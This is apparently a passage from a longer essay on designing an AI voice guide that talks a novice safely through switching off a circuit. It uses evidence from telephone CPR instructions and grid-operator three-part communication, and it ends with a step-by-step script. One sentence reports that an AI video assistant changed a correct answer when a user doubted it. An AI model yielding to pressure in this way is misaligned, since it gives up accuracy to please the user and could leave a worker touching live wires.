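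Noticing a mistake also depends on whether it has a visible effect. In the invented example of 1,000 workers, 160 had a finger on the wrong switch and said "yes, got it". If all of them turn it off and nine in ten see that the ceiling light is still on, 16 carry on with live wires above them. But many people turn a light off at the wall before they work on it. If all 160 have done that, the light is off whichever switch they choose, and they all carry on.

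Novices have the added difficulty of not knowing what should happen next. In *Lost in Instructions*, the only person who did well at assembly was a former carpenter, who got 75 percent of the steps right on the desk organiser and all of them on the ring light. Participants who were at least as skilled with AI tools but had no such background struggled. His experience didn't help him with the timer or the alarm clock. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1987) likewise observed that errors involving the wrong equipment seemed more frequent at plants with little operating experience. People who ask an AI how to change a light fitting are mostly novices at that job, so they are the least likely to notice a mistake.

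Experience doesn't always prevent these mistakes either. The operator at Illiopolis noticed that something was wrong but drew the wrong conclusion. A guide can make the right conclusion easier to reach by stating it in advance. For example, before the worker touches the fuse box, the guide can have them turn on the ceiling light at the wall and tell them that if the light stays on after they turn off the switch in the box, they should assume it's the wrong switch and stop.

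## Rules from emergency calls and power-grid switching

Two older trades also guide physical tasks remotely. Emergency dispatchers tell callers where to press on the chest of a person whose heart has stopped, and researchers have measured where callers place their hands. Power-grid control-room staff tell workers which switch to operate, following written rules on how to give the instruction.

### Where is the centre of the chest?

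A person whose heart has stopped needs someone to press hard and fast on the lower half of the breastbone until an ambulance arrives. This is the main part of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Many callers have never done it and can't name the place, so dispatchers often direct them to "the centre of the chest".

Birkenes, Myklebust and Kramer-Johansen (2013), in *New pre-arrival instructions can avoid abdominal hand placement for chest compressions*, compared an existing instruction for hand placement with a new one. Thirty-six lay people in Norway followed a voice on a speakerphone and placed their hands on a real man lying on the floor in underwear, a shirt and a sweater. Half heard the existing instruction, which was to kneel beside the chest and put their hands in its centre. The others heard the new one, which was to lay the man's nearest arm straight out, kneel with one knee on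 each side of it, and put their hands midway between the nipples.

| Where the hands went | "Centre of the chest" | Arm and nipples |
|---|---|---|
| On or above the line between the nipples | 2 | 11 |
| Below that line but above the abdomen | 11 | 7 |
| On the abdomen | 5 | 0 |

If one fewer person in the first group had chosen the abdomen, the difference in the last row could have been due to chance. The difference in hand position is firmer evidence. Hands landed 47 millimetres higher on average with the new wording, and their positions varied less.

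A dispatcher and a caller can understand "the centre of the chest" to mean different places. In an earlier simulation, Birkenes and colleagues saw people take it to mean the centre of the torso. Many also knelt too far down the body, and most of them pressed too low. An arm is easy to find under a sweater, and someone kneeling astride it has the chest in front of them and the abdomen further away. Clothing hid the nipples, so people had to estimate their position. Because both instructions changed at once, the experiment can't show which one helped.

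An AI guide could use the same idea at the pump in the boiler room by asking the worker to stand at the window end before it mentions a valve. The valve at the door end may then be out of reach.

One woman in the "centre" group put the patient's own hands on his chest. The paper gives that instruction once as "one hand" and once as "the heel of your hand", so we can't tell whether the word "your" would have prevented the mistake.

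### When the simple wording works

The old wording, "in the middle of the chest", can work. Hölzing, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2023), in *Potential to enhance telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation with improved instructions*, analysed 41 simulated calls in Germany in which the dispatcher used it. About nine in ten callers put the heel of the hand inside a 9-centimetre square at the centre of a manikin's chest. Nearly all of them had first removed the manikin's clothing on the dispatcher's instructions, which may have made the chest easier to find.

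In *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment*, Caplliure-Llopis, Bonet and colleagues (2025) placed six calls to real dispatchers in Spain who didn't know that the emergencies were simulated. All six dispatchers mentioned the centre of the chest, but only three callers put their hands in the right place. Six calls are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a correct instruction can still lead to the wrong spot.

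Dainty, Debaty and colleagues (2024) reviewed 31 studies in *Interventions to optimize dispatcher-assisted CPR instructions*. In one trial, the instruction to remove the patient's clothing delayed the first compression from 79 to 109 seconds, and the compressions were no deeper or better timed. The review doesn't list hand position among that trial's results, so it doesn't show whether a bare chest makes the right place easier to find.

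A longer question doesn't necessarily delay the caller. In the German calls, the dispatcher at first asked whether the patient was breathing normally, and 64 percent of callers checked. Later the dispatcher asked whether the chest rose and fell when the caller tilted the head back, and 93 percent checked. Callers who heard the longer question also began compressions sooner, after 80 seconds instead of 95. The dispatcher used the old wording in the first 20 simulations and the new wording in the rest, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

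The longer question is hard to answer without tilting the head and looking. Similarly, "What number is on the switch?" is harder to answer without looking at the switch than "Have you found it?"

*Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, a 2026 simulation with university students, also supports telling callers where to position their bodies. Cues such as kneeling beside the chest seemed to help novices who hesitated or misplaced their hands, but this observation was qualitative, so it is weaker evidence than the Norwegian measurements.

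### What video adds to the call

Dispatchers in some places can now ask for live video from the caller's phone. Dainty and colleagues list several simulations that compared video with speech alone, though the simulations didn't all measure hand position in the same way.

| Simulation | Hands correctly placed, speech alone | Hands correctly placed, video |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2011 | 43.6% | 71.8% |
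| South Korea, 2021, with a quick switch to video | 82.4% | 92.7% |
| Belgium, 2022, child manikin, untrained callers | 23.4% | 60% |
| Belgium, 2022, child manikin, trained callers | 76.7% | 80% |

In the Belgian trial, video helped untrained callers far more than trained ones. However, *Quality of audio-assisted versus video-assisted dispatcher-instructed bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a 2018 meta-analysis of earlier trials, found no reliable difference in hand position and found that callers with video began compressions a median of 31.5 seconds later. With video, the first compression came 29 seconds later in a Taiwanese simulation but 27 seconds sooner in the 2011 Korean one.

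Newer reviews haven't settled the matter. *Video-Assisted Versus Audio-Assisted Dispatcher Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation for Optimizing Compression Quality* (2025) combined 15 simulation trials involving 1,556 people. Video improved compression speed, but hand position was not among the outcomes.

*Live video from bystanders' smartphones to improve cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Linderoth, Rosenkrantz and colleagues, 2021) analyzes recordings of 90 people giving compressions during 52 emergency calls in Denmark. Thirty-eight had their hands in the wrong place, and 23 of those improved after the dispatcher used the video to coach them. The researchers judged hand positions by eye and had no comparison group without video, so some people might have improved anyway.

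The evidence for video is weaker than Hussain and Soldera (2025) suggest in *Telemedicine in cardiac arrest protocols*, where they conclude that it significantly improves survival. In a Korean study of 1,720 patients, 14.3 percent survived to leave hospital after video calls and 8.9 percent after ordinary calls, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients, the gap could have been due to chance. The 2026 *Indian Society of Electrocardiology Position Statement on Improving CPR Awareness* considers the evidence insufficient to recommend video widely.

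Delay matters more in these calls than at a fuse box. Birkenes and colleagues cite an estimate that survival falls by 2.3 percent for each minute's delay in starting CPR. On that estimate, waiting 31.5 seconds for video lowers survival by about 1.2 percent, and better compressions would have to make up for that. A live wire in the ceiling is harmless while nobody touches it, so an AI guide can take half a minute to get a good picture.

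### When the camera hides the mistake

Someone alone with a patient has to put the phone down before starting compressions. In *Video Streaming or Telephone Communication During Emergency Medical Services Dispatch Calls*, a Danish trial published in 2025, dispatchers did not use video when only one person was there to give CPR. In *Feasibility of video-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation when the lay responder is alone*, Bánfai, Betlehem and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten people could manage video-assisted CPR by themselves. All ten propped the phone against an object, such as a table leg or a shoe, and got the chest in view. This took an average of 23 seconds in a living room and 34 seconds in a yard.

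Five CPR instructors later watched the recordings and rated hand placement and compression depth as the hardest things to judge. They assessed depth correctly in only 32 percent of cases.

A clear view of the scene can even lead a dispatcher to approve a mistake. Barcala-Furelos, Aranda-García and colleagues (2023), in *Are smart glasses feasible for dispatch prehospital assistance during on-boat cardiac arrest?*, had 12 fishermen treat a manikin on a moving boat while a dispatcher on land watched through their smart glasses. The dispatcher judged every fisherman's hand position correct, but an instructor on the boat judged that a third of them had their hands in the wrong place. Continuous coaching made compressions deeper, but the share in the right place only rose from 53 percent before coaching to 54 percent during it.

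Barcala-Furelos and colleagues explain that the view from above showed the chest sinking but hid the part of the hand that touched it. The chest also went out of view when the fisherman's head moved forward over his arms. The researchers suggest asking the wearer to look at their own hands during the first compressions.

Telling callers how to film may help. *Video livestreaming from medical emergency callers' smartphones to emergency medical dispatch centres* describes an Israeli simulation in which callers with a set procedure for filming kept their hands correctly placed for more of the time than callers with only a telephone. Similarly, a person at a fuse box could be told to keep their finger from covering the number.

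### Instruction, repetition, confirmation

On the power grid, a controller may be far from the switch that a worker is about to open. North American grid operators use three-part communication for such instructions:

1. The controller gives the instruction, for example "Open switch 114".
2. The worker repeats it: "Open switch 114".
3. The controller confirms that the repetition is correct, or corrects it and starts again.

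The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability rules for the grid, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In April 2015 FERC approved COM-002-4, which requires both the issuer and the receiver of an operating instruction to use three-part communication (FERC, 2015). The companies must also agree on their procedures in advance and train their staff to follow them.

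Utilities also apply the method to crews in the field. SnoPUD's *Communications*, part of the switching rules of a public utility in Washington State, requires the controller to speak directly to the employee in charge of operating the switch. Both identify themselves before they exchange an order. Some of the copier customers had a colleague relay the instructions, which adds a person who can mishear or misidentify the part. An AI guide should likewise speak directly to the person doing the task.

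NERC's *COM-002-4 Rationale and Technical Justification* explains that one standard covers both emergencies and ordinary work because consistent communication should reduce confusion when people are under stress. In comments on a draft, published by NERC (2013), one respondent objected that having to repeat an instruction could make an already unstable situation worse. The objection has some merit on a failing power grid, where seconds may matter, but much less at a fuse box.

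Measurements of how many errors three-part communication prevents are hard to find. FERC expected the revised rules to make the grid more reliable, but that is a judgement, not a comparison of error rates. NERC's *COM-002-4* requires companies to check at least once every 12 months whether staff follow the procedures and whether the procedures work. The developer of an AI guide also needs both checks, because a guide can follow its script perfectly while workers keep choosing the wrong switch.

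### Labels that fit only one device

"Open switch 114" identifies the right switch if only one device at the site has that number and the number is marked on the device. Poor labelling contributed to 19 of the 35 nuclear cases in which people worked on the wrong equipment. But both reactors at Illiopolis had their own numbers, so a unique label doesn't help if nobody reads it before acting.

Most home fuse boxes label switches by room, but one room may have several circuits. Before the job starts, the worker can stick a numbered piece of tape beside each switch so that the guide can say "number 4" instead of "the kitchen switch".

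The new numbers should indicate only position. If the worker writes "ceiling light" on the tape because the guide believes that switch feeds the light, the next person will trust a label that was only a guess. The worker can add that description after a test shows what the switch controls.

### What a repeated instruction can't show

A correct repetition shows that the worker heard the words, not that their finger is on the right switch.

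In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 workers have a finger on the wrong switch. Suppose 20 of them misheard the guide, and the other 180 heard correctly but picked the wrong switch. Even if repeating the instruction exposes all 20 mishearings, 180 of the 980 workers who repeat it correctly are still at the wrong switch. A correct repetition therefore lowers the chance of a wrong switch only from 20 to 18.4 percent.

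If the guide then asks for a number it hasn't mentioned, and 2 percent of workers at the wrong switch happen to give the right one, about 4 of the 180 remain. The figures are invented, but they show why the worker's answer needs to come from the device.

| What went wrong | Does repetition expose it? | Does reading the label on the device? | Does testing the wires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker misheard the number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
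| The worker heard correctly but found the wrong switch | No | Yes | Yes |
| The finger slipped to the next switch after the reading | No | No | Yes |
| The label on the switch is wrong | No | No | Yes |
| The guide chose the wrong switch | No | No | Yes |

Pausing before acting helps catch a slipped finger. After reading the number, the worker keeps the finger still and looks at the number again before moving the switch.

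Testing the wires is the only step in the table that doesn't depend on anyone using the right name. A voltage tester shows whether electricity is present where the worker is about to put their hands, even if the label is wrong or they turned off the wrong switch.

The tester can fail too. If its battery is flat, it may not detect a live wire, so a "no voltage" reading alone doesn't prove that the wire is dead. Electricians therefore check the tester on something they know is live, test the wires, and check the tester again. Pen-shaped testers that sense voltage without touching the metal can miss a live wire, so a two-probe tester is better for this job.

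### A script for the fuse box

The worker wants to turn off the kitchen ceiling light. Its switch is the fourth from the left in the top row and is marked "kitchen", with a 6 printed on it. The guide has a complete list of the labels. The worker is legally allowed to do the job, has a two-probe tester, and knows how to use it safely. If any of these conditions is not met, the guide should stop and recommend an electrician.

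1. Prepare a visible sign. "Turn on the kitchen ceiling light and the bathroom light. If the kitchen light stays on after you turn off a switch, it was the wrong switch, so stop and tell me."

2. Find the switch. "In the top row, find the one marked 'bathroom'. The switch next to it is marked 'kitchen'. Hold a finger just below that one and don't move anything yet."

3. Read the device. "What are the label and the number on that switch?" The guide continues only if the answer is "kitchen" and "6". If the worker reads out "32", the guide says, "That's the other kitchen switch. Leave it on and move your finger one switch to the right." It then asks for the label and number again.

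4. Pause and repeat. "Keep your finger there and tell me what you're going to do." If the worker says they will turn off the kitchen switch with the 6, the guide replies, "Correct. Look at the number once more, then turn off only that switch."

5. Check the result. "Is the kitchen light off and the bathroom light still on?" If the kitchen light is on, the worker turns the switch back on and they return to step 2. If both lights are off, the worker may have turned off the main switch, and the guide has to find out before going on.

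6. Keep it off. "Put tape over the switch and tell everyone in the house to leave it alone."

7. Test the wires. "Check your tester at a kitchen socket. Before you touch any wire in the ceiling, test all of them, then check the tester at the socket again." If the tester shows voltage in the ceiling or nothing at the socket, the worker stops and keeps their hands away from the wires.

The guide doesn't mention the 6 until the worker has read it out. Once the guide has identified the switch, repetition can confirm what the worker will do to it.

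Checking the tester on a kitchen socket can also reveal a switching mistake. The sockets should still be live, so if one is dead, the worker may have turned off the 32 instead of the 6. The worker needs to test all the wires in the ceiling because a light fitting can contain wires from more than one circuit.

### What the AI can do and what it can't

Current AI systems can hold this conversation and can often read labels from a sharp photograph, but they can't feel a switch, operate a tester or make the worker wait.

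| Part of the job | What the AI or its software can do now | What needs the worker or equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the switch | Choose the landmark and hold back the number | A complete view or reading of the labels |
| Confirming the switch | Compare the answer with the stored label and number | Reading the switch under the finger |
| Giving the go-ahead | Withhold "turn it off" until the answer matches | Pausing, then moving only that switch |
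| Checking the lights | Ask about both rooms, or look if a camera shows them | Looking at both lights |
| Testing the wires | Give the steps in order and ask for each reading | A working tester, used on the right wires |

Ordinary software should make the comparison in the second row. A worker in a hurry may insist that the 32 is close enough, and ChatGPT's live video feature changed a correct answer when a user doubted it. A program that compares "32" with a stored "6" will report a mismatch whatever the worker says.

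The last row is the hardest for an AI to verify. A worker saying "It's dead" from the top of a ladder is no better evidence than a worker saying "okay" at the fuse box, so the guide should ask what the tester showed at the socket, at each wire, and at the socket again. If the phone can stand somewhere safe with the tester's display in view, the AI can read the results too, but it still can't be sure that the probes touched bare metal. If there is any doubt, the worker should leave the fitting alone and call an electrician.
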